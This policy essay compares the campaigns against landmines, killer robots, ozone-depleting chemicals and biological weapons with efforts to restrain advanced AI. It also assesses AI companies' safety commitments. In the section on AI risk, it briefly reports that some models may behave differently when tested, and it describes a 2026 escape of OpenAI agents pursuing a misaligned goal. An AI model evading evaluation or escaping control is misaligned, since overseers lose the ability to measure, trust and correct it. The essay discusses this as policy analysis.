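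The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 and borrowed much of its strategy, and some of its staff, from the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. By 2020 it had 160 member organizations in 66 countries and had been lobbying at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for years. Thirty states supported a ban, about as many as supported a landmine ban when Canada announced its plan in 1996, but no state took the lead as Canada had.

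Rosert and Sauer argue that the strategy borrowed from the landmine campaign did not suit autonomous weapons. A mine is an object that soldiers can recognize, while autonomy is a function that armies can add to almost any weapon and use for only part of a task. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury, and campaigners had no photographs of victims. They argued that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, but better technology could make that argument obsolete. The name "killer robots" also makes the weapons sound like science fiction, which lets opponents dismiss regulation as premature.

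Another case in the same study should encourage people who worry about future harms. In 1995 the members of the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, although armies had hardly used them. Campaigners had few blinded veterans to point to, but everyone can imagine losing their sight. The Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and used the findings to persuade governments in private. The United States first opposed a ban but later led the support for one, and it won a narrow text that didn't restrict other military lasers. So a norm can form against a harm that has barely begun, at least when people can picture the injury and armies can keep most of what they want.

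Rosert and Sauer advise the campaign against autonomous weapons to seek a rule that people must keep meaningful control over the use of force, instead of a ban on a category of weapon. They would base this rule on human dignity, because the objection that a machine should not decide who dies would still apply if the software improved. They also suggest that the campaign press the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to decide by majority vote before taking the issue to another forum.

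The campaign has gained a lot of support since then, but governments had still not begun negotiating a treaty when the CCW's latest review conference opened in November 2026. Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on the subject. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, had proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years, with a draft by 2028. Seven countries had wanted a draft in 2027.

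The conference was scheduled to decide on a mandate between 16 and 20 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia stalled the talks on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count from the middle of that week.

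Ninety-eight states are about half of the UN's members, far more than 15% or a third. Support for the mine ban grew from 34 states to 122 in twenty months, while support for rules on autonomous weapons took more than six years to grow from 30 to 98. The 98 also include states that want a binding treaty but not necessarily a ban. This counts against the idea that a norm tips whenever enough states support it. Somebody also has to be willing to negotiate without the states that object, which only makes sense if the treaty would still achieve something without them.

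### Why AI is harder than mines

A mine treaty without Russia and China could still achieve a great deal because many countries had mines to destroy. Each new member gave up weapons of its own, which made its citizens safer. Very few countries can build frontier AI, so if a hundred others signed a treaty against building uncontrollable systems, nearly all of them would be promising not to do something they could not do anyway. Bower's argument suggests that such a treaty might still put pressure on the United States and China, but almost all of its effect would have to come from that pressure.

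The small number of builders is also an advantage. If Washington and Beijing agreed on restraint, they would address most of the problem without having to persuade 190 governments. Such a deal would resemble arms control between rivals more than the Ottawa process, and praise for small countries that take the lead would contribute much less than it did to the landmine ban.

The ICBL could also point to people injured by landmines, while campaigners for restraint in AI have only a forecast of harm. The ban on blinding lasers suggests that a predicted harm can be enough to win a prohibition, but blindness is familiar and a laser's effect is immediate. Misuse of AI to make a biological weapon resembles that case more than loss of control does.

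The largest difference between the landmine campaign and the campaign for AI restraint is what states would have to give up. The ICBL could tell generals that mines were of little use and cite studies to support this. Campaigners for AI restraint cannot say the same about AI, because their warnings depend on the technology being extraordinarily powerful. The countries near Russia left the mine treaty once they decided that a fairly crude weapon was worth having again. Governments that believe AI will determine which country is strongest have a much stronger incentive to refuse restraint from the start.

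Rosert and Sauer's advice to demand human control instead of a ban may carry over better. The leaders who signed the September 2026 appeal on frontier AI used similar language, and a state can accept a demand for human control without renouncing the technology. However, an inspector can at least ask whether a person approved a weapon's target, while nobody has an equivalent test for whether people control a system more capable than they are.

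When Finland published that appeal with Norway, it asked the world to keep control of AI, a technology that other countries are building. Eight months earlier, Finland had left the Mine Ban Treaty, which barred it from having antipersonnel mines, a weapon it wanted.

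## What does the ozone agreement show?

No country has left the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, whereas governments near Russia left the mine treaty because they wanted mines again. The protocol succeeded even though companies earned billions of dollars from the chemicals, so it is the most encouraging precedent for people who want governments to act on a scientific forecast about a profitable technology. But many countries also had selfish reasons to join, so it is less clear that the protocol succeeded because of a norm.

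### From a prediction to a universal treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were first widely used in refrigerators, because the alternatives were flammable or poisonous, and later mostly in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. The ozone layer shields people from ultraviolet light, and other researchers had recently linked its loss to skin cancer.

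*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes the early response to the hypothesis that CFCs damage the ozone layer. An executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told the US Senate that the hypothesis was purely speculative. American consumers still cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in non-essential sprays. European governments mostly settled for voluntary codes. American enthusiasm faded under Ronald Reagan, and in 1982 some US delegates said that the aerosol ban had been a mistake. In 1983, after the EPA's leadership changed, the United States began asking other countries to copy the ban.

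Twenty-eight countries signed the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985, according to Global Issues' *Healing the ozone layer* (2025). They agreed to cooperate on research and to take "appropriate" measures, without specifying any. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. By 1987, this ozone hole was as large as the United States.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The United States had wanted to cut CFCs by 95%, while the European Community had wanted only to freeze them, so they compromised on a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten extra years to meet each obligation, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

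The members agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC use in rich countries by 2000, and later moved the deadline to 1996. Amendments in 1992 and 1997 added more chemicals and a licensing system to combat smuggling. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, counts 198 parties, every country in the world. They have phased out 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, or about 1.8 million tonnes, weighted by how much ozone each substance destroys.

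Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol after they had seen damage to the ozone layer but while scientists were still establishing the cause. The ozone hole had been public knowledge for two years when governments first agreed to cuts, and the NASA panel that confirmed CFCs as the main cause reported only in 1988. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) calls the protocol the first global environmental treaty on a problem that was still theoretical, but that description fits the earlier Vienna Convention better because the hole was already known by the time of the protocol.

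### Haas's account

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives much of the credit for the agreement to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists among its members the scientists Rowland, Molina and NASA's Robert Watson, and the State Department official Richard Benedick, who negotiated for the United States.

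These people had influence because governments could not easily check the science themselves. Computer models of the upper atmosphere included up to about 150 chemical reactions and other processes, and the results depended heavily on the assumptions. Raising the assumed growth in CFC emissions from 1.2% to 2.5% a year, for example, increased the projected harm to health by 90%. Members of the community gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Some persuaded individual officials, while others gained control of the channels through which governments made decisions. In Haas's view, their most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, because other governments and companies then had to respond to those two.

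This helps explain why the treaty came when it did and why it was so strict. It doesn't explain why the British government resisted deep cuts throughout the negotiations, even though British scientists had discovered the ozone hole. Britain had a large CFC producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, and exported a lot of CFCs. The government came to support deep cuts only later, and by then the company had also seen that it could make money from substitutes.

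### Profit, cost and trade

European officials suspected that American companies wanted a treaty because they had secretly developed substitutes. DeSombre rejects this, noting that DuPont stopped looking for new substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when international rules already looked likely. Sunstein writes that American industry changed its position that year apparently because of significant progress on substitutes, but by DeSombre's dates there was little time for such progress.

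DuPont also had reason to support a treaty because it expected strict rules at home anyway and didn't want foreign competitors to escape them. Many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so companies could sell them only if the law made customers switch. In 1988, a year after the treaty, DuPont and others announced competitively priced substitutes for some uses. Companies did have a profit motive, but largely because of regulation. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, accepts part of this but warns against assuming that companies merely adapted to rules imposed on them, since the solution depended on technology they controlled.

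Sunstein's own explanation is that the treaty's benefits to the United States far exceeded its costs. The EPA estimated that it would cost the country $21 billion and bring $3,575 billion in benefits, about 170 times as much. Even if the United States had made the same cuts alone, the estimated benefits were $1,373 billion, so it had no reason to cheat, whatever other countries did. Sunstein contrasts this with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which, according to prominent analyses, would cost the United States more than it gained. The Senate voted 95 to 0 against that kind of agreement.

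The estimates are weaker evidence about motive than they look, because the American aerosol ban came nine years before the cost-benefit study that helped settle the argument inside Reagan's government. Sunstein replies that citizens and officials also made the calculation informally, which is plausible but hard to test. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann has criticized both camps. *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol* (Grundmann 1998) finds neither corporate profit nor scientific consensus a sufficient explanation, and *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (Grundmann 2012) disputes the lesson Sunstein draws about cost-benefit analysis.

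The explanations also overlap. Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and nobody could have made that estimate without the scientists Haas describes. Economists usually give distant benefits much less weight than present ones. The American officials reduced that weight relatively little, which Sunstein concedes may show some altruism towards future Americans. The calculation of self-interest therefore included a moral judgement.

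Nearly every poor country joined the ozone agreement, which neither skin cancer nor DuPont explains. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, emphasizes a rule that banned members from trading CFCs, and products containing them, with non-members. Other countries believed the threat because restricting trade would benefit members by keeping production from moving outside the treaty. Members never had to carry it out. From 1990, rich countries also paid poorer countries' compliance costs, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

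As more countries joined the ozone agreement, the market open to non-members shrank. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the result as a tipping point that all but forced the remaining countries to join. Granovetter's threshold model fits this well, but governments joined to keep access to a market, not because refusing was shameful. A chart of ratifications by year would look the same as one for a norm cascade.

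### How much is left for norms?

Norms probably explain why many Americans stopped buying spray cans in the 1970s better than they explain the spread of the treaty. Stopping gave a person no protection, because one person's deodorant makes no measurable difference to the ozone layer. Millions of people stopped anyway, under no legal obligation. However, spray cans were easy to give up, and Sunstein also stresses that skin cancer is easy to imagine.

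Fewer people made the harder sacrifices. In the 1990s, adapting a car's air conditioner to a substitute cost between $200 and $800, and many garages refilled the old units with smuggled CFCs instead. DeSombre cites an industry estimate that up to 20% of the CFCs then in use may have come from the black market. In some American ports, CFCs were the most valuable smuggled good after narcotics. The garages knew what they were using, though some drivers may not have.

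The norm took hold more firmly among officials. In 2016 they extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer. The officials had worked together for three decades and used a procedure they trusted. Finnemore and Sikkink describe this kind of internalization by repetition.

Governments' interests explain most of the Montreal Protocol's success. Scientists helped governments recognize those interests, and a norm may have helped start the process in the United States. The treaty therefore offers only modest support for the idea that a norm can make states give up something they badly want.

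### Does AI have the same advantages?

Barrett calls the starting conditions for the ozone treaty unusually favourable. AI shares only some of them.

| Factor | Ozone | AI risk | AI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity | Tonnes of CFCs and the thickness of the ozone layer | Computing power, but no agreed measure of danger | Worse |
| Expert agreement on the cause | Strong by 1988 | Agreement on some mechanisms, not on how likely catastrophe is | Worse |
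| A substitute | Some available a year after the treaty | Specialized AI, for some tasks | Worse |
| Few producers | A few large chemical companies | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Better, except for copying |
| Support from the leading power | The United States pressed for deep cuts | The United States rejects global rules | Worse at present |
| A penalty for staying out | A ban on trade with non-members | None, though access to chips could serve | Unclear |

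The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, reported in July that AI's abilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure them. Models now get nearly perfect scores on many tests, and some may recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. Chemists could estimate how much ozone a tonne of CFCs would destroy. A regulator can count the chips in a data centre, but nobody can convert that number into a probability of losing control of AI.

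The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents may have been AI's counterpart to the ozone hole. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel's announcement of a September brief, co-chair Yoshua Bengio says the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. But the ozone hole came back every year and any country could measure it, whereas the AI incident was over by the time OpenAI disclosed it. Sceptics could also attribute the incident to poor security at one company. The panel itself says basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, although it considers the agents' goals the more serious problem.

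The CFC case shows that governments can start negotiating before a substitute exists. Specialized AI could replace general systems for some purposes. The panel cites AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. But specialized AI can't replace a system meant to do almost any job. A closer equivalent to a CFC substitute would be a general system that people could reliably control. A strict law might make companies look for one, as the prospect of regulation did with CFCs. But chemists only had to find another cooling fluid, while nobody knows whether a superhuman system can be reliably controlled.

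For an agreement like the one on ozone, AI's clearest advantage is that its industry is concentrated. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. At several steps in making advanced chips, a single company, such as the Dutch firm ASML or Taiwan's TSMC, controls at least 80% of the market. Governments could use these bottlenecks to see who is building large systems. But a published model is harder to control than CFCs, because anyone can copy it for almost nothing, while a smuggler has to obtain another canister for every sale.

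Treaty members could use those same bottlenecks to penalize countries that refuse to join. Barrett's analysis suggests that such a threat works only if the members would benefit from carrying it out. The United States already withholds chips from China as part of their rivalry, and China has good reason to expect this to continue whatever it signs. It is also unclear who would withhold chips from the United States.

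American opposition is a large disadvantage, but it could change. Reagan's government championed the ozone treaty five years after the delegates regretted the aerosol ban. Sunstein's explanation suggests that a similar reversal is more likely for precaution than for restraint. To an American official, precaution looks somewhat like the Montreal Protocol, because Americans are safer if American companies test their models for dangerous abilities, even if Chinese companies do nothing, just as Americans would have gained from cutting CFCs alone. Restraint looks more like the Kyoto Protocol, because American companies that stop development alone may only lose their lead.

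### Scientific panels with and without a treaty

At their first meeting, the members of the Montreal Protocol set up four panels to assess the science, the technology and the economics. The treaty allowed a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered. The change bound every member six months after notification, including those that had voted against it. When an assessment showed that faster cuts were necessary or possible, governments could make those cuts binding without waiting for every parliament to ratify a new agreement. DeSombre adds that people from the oil and gas industry served on panels about halons, which are firefighting chemicals, and then changed how their own companies fought fires.

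AI has two international assessments. Bengio chairs the first, now called the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. DSIT's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* says the first full edition appeared in January 2025, before the Paris summit. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) reports that at the New Delhi summit a year later, Bengio singled out autonomous agents as a key new danger. But neither the Paris nor the New Delhi joint text mentioned catastrophic risk.

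The second is the UN panel, whose members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They come from every region and include two Americans and two Chinese. The July report represents a broad consensus among them, though no member had to endorse every point. According to the report, there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Agreement on this among experts from rival countries is useful to anyone promoting the acknowledgement norm. At the launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that "We can no longer say we did not know", according to UN News (2026), and the report will make it harder for a government that ignores the danger to plead ignorance.

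The AI panel has less power than the ozone panels because it is not allowed to recommend policies or study military uses, and there is no treaty for governments to tighten in response to its findings. Its next annual report will go to a UN discussion in May 2027. It is fairer to compare the AI panels with the 1986 review led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization, which helped lead to the Montreal Protocol. By that standard, the AI panels may be doing their job, and it is too early to blame them for the lack of a treaty.

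Critics also question the panel's neutrality. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it, which could make harm look like nobody's decision. Bengio's position is a separate problem, because he leads both assessments and has signed public calls for a pause and a ban. Haas's scientists also combined research with policy aims, as epistemic communities normally do, but Bengio's advocacy gives governments that dislike the findings an excuse to dismiss them.

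Access to evidence is a more serious weakness. The UN panel reports that companies design most safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share. The British scientists who found the ozone hole used their own instruments in Antarctica and did not depend on DuPont for data.

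## What does the ban on biological weapons show?

The Soviet Union helped write the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official text and record who joins. During the same years, it secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Outsiders could measure the ozone layer, but they had no such way to measure the Soviet stock of biological weapons. A count of signatures would have put the Soviet Union among the norm's leading supporters, and counting signatures on AI declarations could mislead in the same way.

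### Why the United States gave them up

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germs in war, but governments could still make and store them. Many also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so in practice the protocol was a promise not to use these weapons first.

Even this weak norm affected what officials could say. In 1938 the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, boasted that his country was "fully prepared" to use such weapons against an enemy who used them first. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016), Kremlin leaders considered this a gross indiscretion because they wanted people to believe that only capitalist states had them.

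Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, did more than any other scientist to turn a norm against using biological weapons into one against possessing them. He became interested in 1963, when he visited the American germ warfare laboratory at Fort Detrick as a government adviser. An officer there told him that germs were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that a rich nuclear power had no interest in making mass killing cheap, since poorer countries would copy it. He put this argument to Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who was by then President Nixon's national security adviser. In October 1969 he also introduced a meeting at the National Academy of Sciences. The papers from the meeting appeared as Meselson, Bunn and colleagues' *Symposium on Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1970).

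Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, citing their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". A six-month review had found that the weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Germs take days to work, depend on the wind and may infect the attacker's own troops. They also deteriorate in storage, as National Defense University's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* notes. The country gave up little because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

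Nixon's decision to keep chemical weapons suggests that military calculation mattered more than moral revulsion, since revulsion would have led him to give up nerve gas as well as biological weapons. He promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first but kept the stockpile, and American forces continued to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

But the weapons' uselessness can't fully explain the renunciation, because armies often retire useless weapons without announcing it or proposing a treaty. Nixon expected praise for the renunciation, which makes sense only if many people already found germ warfare repugnant. That revulsion probably explains why he made a public promise, which the military review had left him free to do.

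### The Soviet programme

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* says that American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. Governments signed the remaining text on 10 April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975.

| Date | What Soviet leaders did in public | What happened in secret |
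|---|---|---|
| 1971–72 | Dropped their objections and signed | Approved a massive expansion of the weapons programme |
| 1979 | Blamed tainted meat for anthrax deaths in the city of Sverdlovsk | A military plant there had leaked spores |
| 1986–89 | Negotiated cuts in nuclear and conventional arms | Discussed destroying the germ stockpiles but keeping the rest of the programme |
| 1990–91 | Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed | He knew that it did |
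| 1992 | Boris Yeltsin admitted it and promised to end it | The officers who had run it kept their posts |

Much of the new work was done in Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise but answered to the military. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research and production sites across Biopreparat and three ministries, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of germs within a year if war with the United States seemed likely. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 combinations of germs and delivery systems. None of the systems could reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg thinks the targets would have been in Europe. But many former weapons scientists told him and Zilinskas that the target was China.

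The programme's purpose is still uncertain because the decisive documents remain secret. Zilinskas argues that ambitious biologists are partly responsible. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and others wanted money for genetic engineering. They weren't especially interested in weapons but knew that a military argument would persuade the leadership. Ovchinnikov used his expertise to get weapons developed, unlike the atmospheric scientists in Haas's account of the ozone treaty, who helped get a dangerous product banned.

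Soviet officials also doubted that Nixon had kept his word. The security service told weapons scientists that American work continued, and the historians cited in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) think this false belief may have led to a huge expansion of anthrax production. According to Leitenberg, the Army and FBI had tried to encourage the belief through a deception effort that used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States still had a covert programme. The messages continued for more than a year after Nixon's announcement, though the available Soviet documents don't show whether anyone believed them. Still, a government's decision to give up a weapon does little to reassure a rival that can't check whether it has done so.

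### How it came out

At least 66 people died in the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and American officials suspected a weapons plant from the start. For years, Meselson found the Soviet explanation that contaminated meat was to blame plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he was able to visit the city and led the team that disproved it. Others who promote a norm could make the same mistake, because they want to believe that governments are keeping it.

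In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. His defection revealed that the Soviet programme was ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. American and British leaders and officials then raised the matter with Gorbachev's government as many as fifteen times, without success. More scientists defected in 1992, and in September that year Russia agreed to let foreigners into its military laboratories, but its negotiators argued about the terms until the talks failed in 1996. Western governments had more success with the civilian sites, which they paid to convert to peaceful work and could then visit.

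For nearly two decades, therefore, one of the convention's sponsors violated it on a massive scale while the convention was widely praised. Other governments lacked firm proof for most of that time, and they could not tell from the norm's good reputation whether that sponsor obeyed it.

### Why verification failed

The Biological Weapons Convention allows members to keep microbes in types and quantities they can justify for peaceful purposes. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory may use the same microbe in the same kind of tank, so an inspector often has to judge what the owner intends to do with the microbe.

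From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the ban on biological weapons. In July 2001 more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part supported the chairman's text, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said that no amendment could make it acceptable.

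His main reason, set out in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was that there were too many relevant sites to inspect effectively. Chemical weapons need toxic and corrosive ingredients, which for economic reasons companies make in a limited number of recognizable plants that inspectors can list and visit. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites. Inspectors would see a small and nearly random sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Mahley added that visits could expose commercial secrets and American defences against germ attack.

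The argument about numbers is strong against routine visits but weaker against visits to a particular suspicious site, the kind a government would most likely request against a rival. The United States also had more to hide than most, since by Mahley's own account it had the most extensive biodefence programme of any participant. Yet inspections under the protocol might well have missed Biopreparat. Russia kept foreigners out of its military laboratories even after its president had admitted to the weapons programme.

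The latest talks began after a conference in 2022 set up a working group to strengthen the convention. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A deal is further off than that figure suggests, because the group works by consensus and any country can reopen agreed passages until it accepts the whole. Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions, and the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. Even a complete agreement would leave verification to another working group, though it would create bodies for scientific advice and technical cooperation. The final session opens on 7 December 2026, and Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process "risks imploding" without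 a deal.

### A norm against admitting it

No government openly claims to have biological weapons. North Korea has boasted of its nuclear weapons since 2006 but has never claimed to have an offensive biological programme. *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (Radio Free Asia, 2025) quotes a US State Department assessment that it has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" one. The same assessment raised concerns about China, Russia and Iran, according to The Washington Times (2025). Russia has gone back on Yeltsin's confession and now says the Soviet work was purely defensive.

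By the test applied to landmines, denials like these are evidence of a norm, and stronger evidence than an excuse would be. American officials defended mines in Korea as a special case, but Gorbachev never told Margaret Thatcher that the Soviet Union was a special case that needed plague weapons.

But the denials show only that governments accept a norm against admitting to such weapons, not a norm against having them. For decades, the Soviet Union had biological weapons and did not admit it. Zilinskas points out that a secret weapon can't deter anyone, and that the Soviet Union kept the programme even more secret than its nuclear programme because the work was about to become illegal. The norm against admitting to the weapons therefore made violating the ban harder and less useful, but did not prevent it.

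Secrecy also protected the programme from objections by its own staff. Pasechnik said that for a long time he did not know his work broke the treaty, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). Professional training, which Finnemore and Sikkink consider very important for internalization, can't make people refuse to break a rule if they don't know they are breaking it.

The evidence for a norm against having the weapons is harder to interpret. CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in preventing their spread, which many experts had feared. That is plausible, but most countries had little use for the weapons, and those that complied may have made the same calculation as Nixon. A better test would be a government that badly wanted biological weapons, could have hidden them, and still chose not to have them, but such a government would leave little evidence.

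Developers can publicly praise the precaution and restraint norms while secretly breaking them. This is hardly a problem for the acknowledgement norm, which requires little beyond speech. A duty to publish test results is somewhat harder to evade than a promise not to build something, because outsiders can see that a report is missing but may not detect a hidden training run.

### The scientists who stopped

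Biologists once held back from research they wanted to do. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one organism into another. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that spliced in DNA from viruses that cause tumours or infect animals. About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California, where AI researchers would adopt their own principles in 2017. The 1975 meeting replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. In 1976 the main American funder of medical research made similar rules a condition of its grants.

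As far as anyone knows, university researchers kept to the moratorium. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and no company yet sold anything made with it. The people who asked for the pause led the field and were giving up their own experiments. They asked for a delay of months and had already planned a meeting to review it.

The authorities could relax the restrictions as reassuring results accumulated, because biologists were able to test the fear behind them. Biologists bred a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which made an escape less dangerous. In 1979 researchers reported that DNA from a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself.

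The moratorium did not stop secret research. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting, whose organizers had left biological weapons off the agenda. Meanwhile, Zilinskas reports, the Soviet programme was adding antibiotic-resistance genes to plague bacteria, the kind of experiment that Berg's letter had asked everyone to defer.

The 2023 call to pause AI training had few of these advantages. Most of its signatories were asking other people to stop, and the companies they were asking were already selling their models. The call also didn't come with an experiment that could show when it was safe to resume. Nobody has an AI equivalent of the weakened bacterium, a system that researchers know could do no harm if it escaped.

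### Is AI easier or harder to hide?

AI is dual-use much as biology is, since a model that helps design vaccines may also help design a pathogen. Frontier developers are easier to find than germ laboratories because they need so many chips, so Mahley's objection about tens of thousands of sites applies less to AI. But while inspectors can test a sample from a suspect fermentation tank for anthrax, they have no comparable test for a model.

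Copying is a greater problem with AI than with biological weapons. A germ multiplies by itself, but turning it into a weapon takes skills that are difficult to pass on, such as making particles that survive in the air. Leitenberg found no sign that the Soviet programme spread to other countries, even after the Soviet Union collapsed. Someone who steals an AI model gets its skills too, and needs only enough computers to run it.

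The largest difference between biological weapons and AI is commercial. Biological weapons never had paying customers, and drug companies could continue nearly all their research under the ban. In 2001 the United States rejected the protocol partly because inspections might have exposed some of these companies' trade secrets. The restraint norm would demand much more of AI companies, which would have to give up the product they most want to build.

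## Do AI developers act on the concern when it is costly?

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to sell the next month. The company confirmed that the model had fallen short of its safety standard, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. This decision alone doesn't show that OpenAI had accepted the precaution norm, since a carmaker would also hold back a car whose new brakes had failed a test. Political scientists have had a similar difficulty interpreting the behavior of governments that sign human rights treaties, and some of their methods also work for companies.

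### How to tell acceptance from words

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink studied how governments that abused their citizens came to respect human rights. Their "spiral model" has five phases. At first the government represses its opponents and few people abroad notice. When activists publicize the abuses, it denies that foreigners have any right to judge it. As the pressure grows, it makes tactical concessions, such as freeing some prisoners to get foreign aid back. In the fourth phase, called prescriptive status, it ratifies treaties, changes its laws and stops disputing the norm, although abuses may continue. It consistently follows the rules only in the fifth phase. A government can get stuck at any point or slip back.

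Risse and Sikkink, in *The socialization of international human rights norms into domestic practices*, argue that governments almost always start adopting human rights norms out of self-interest. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos adopted some of these norms for instrumental reasons and never came to believe in them, but the government of his successor, Corazon Aquino, did. So an AI company that publishes a safety framework only to please regulators may still be at the start of a real change.

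Public statements can also constrain people who did not mean them. Frank Schimmelfennig called this rhetorical entrapment and used the European Union's eastward expansion as his example. Several members expected to lose from expansion, but they had declared for decades that the union was open to all European democracies. When supporters of expansion quoted these declarations, those members could not refuse without looking like hypocrites. Risse and Sikkink describe a similar case in the United States. The Reagan administration first used democracy as an argument against left-wing governments, and then felt obliged to press friendly dictatorships in Chile and Uruguay on democracy as well.

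Entrapment requires somebody to notice when words and conduct differ. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how organizations keep people from noticing, through what they called decoupling. An organization adopts the formal policies that outsiders expect, because this makes it look legitimate, while its staff work much as they did before. Managers avoid inspecting the work closely, since an inspection would expose the gap.

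These ideas suggest five tests of whether a company has accepted a norm. It should follow the norm even when that is expensive, and even when outsiders can't see. After a breach, it should show shame or at least offer an excuse, though an excuse is weaker evidence than any of the other signs. Compliance should survive a change of leaders, as it did in the Philippines. Finally, staff should have stopped debating whether to comply.

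### Scores for promises

By 2024, sixteen companies had accepted eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release, that the White House first drew up in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only slightly above half. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

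The study measures disclosure better than conduct. A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well without describing how could receive one. A company with excellent documents and careless staff would score highly, so the study would miss decoupling between policy and practice.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. This was a limited form of the restraint norm. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready in time and did not publish a final framework until August 2025.

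In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of the resulting documents on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure what the companies promised, so a company could keep every promise in its framework and still score badly.

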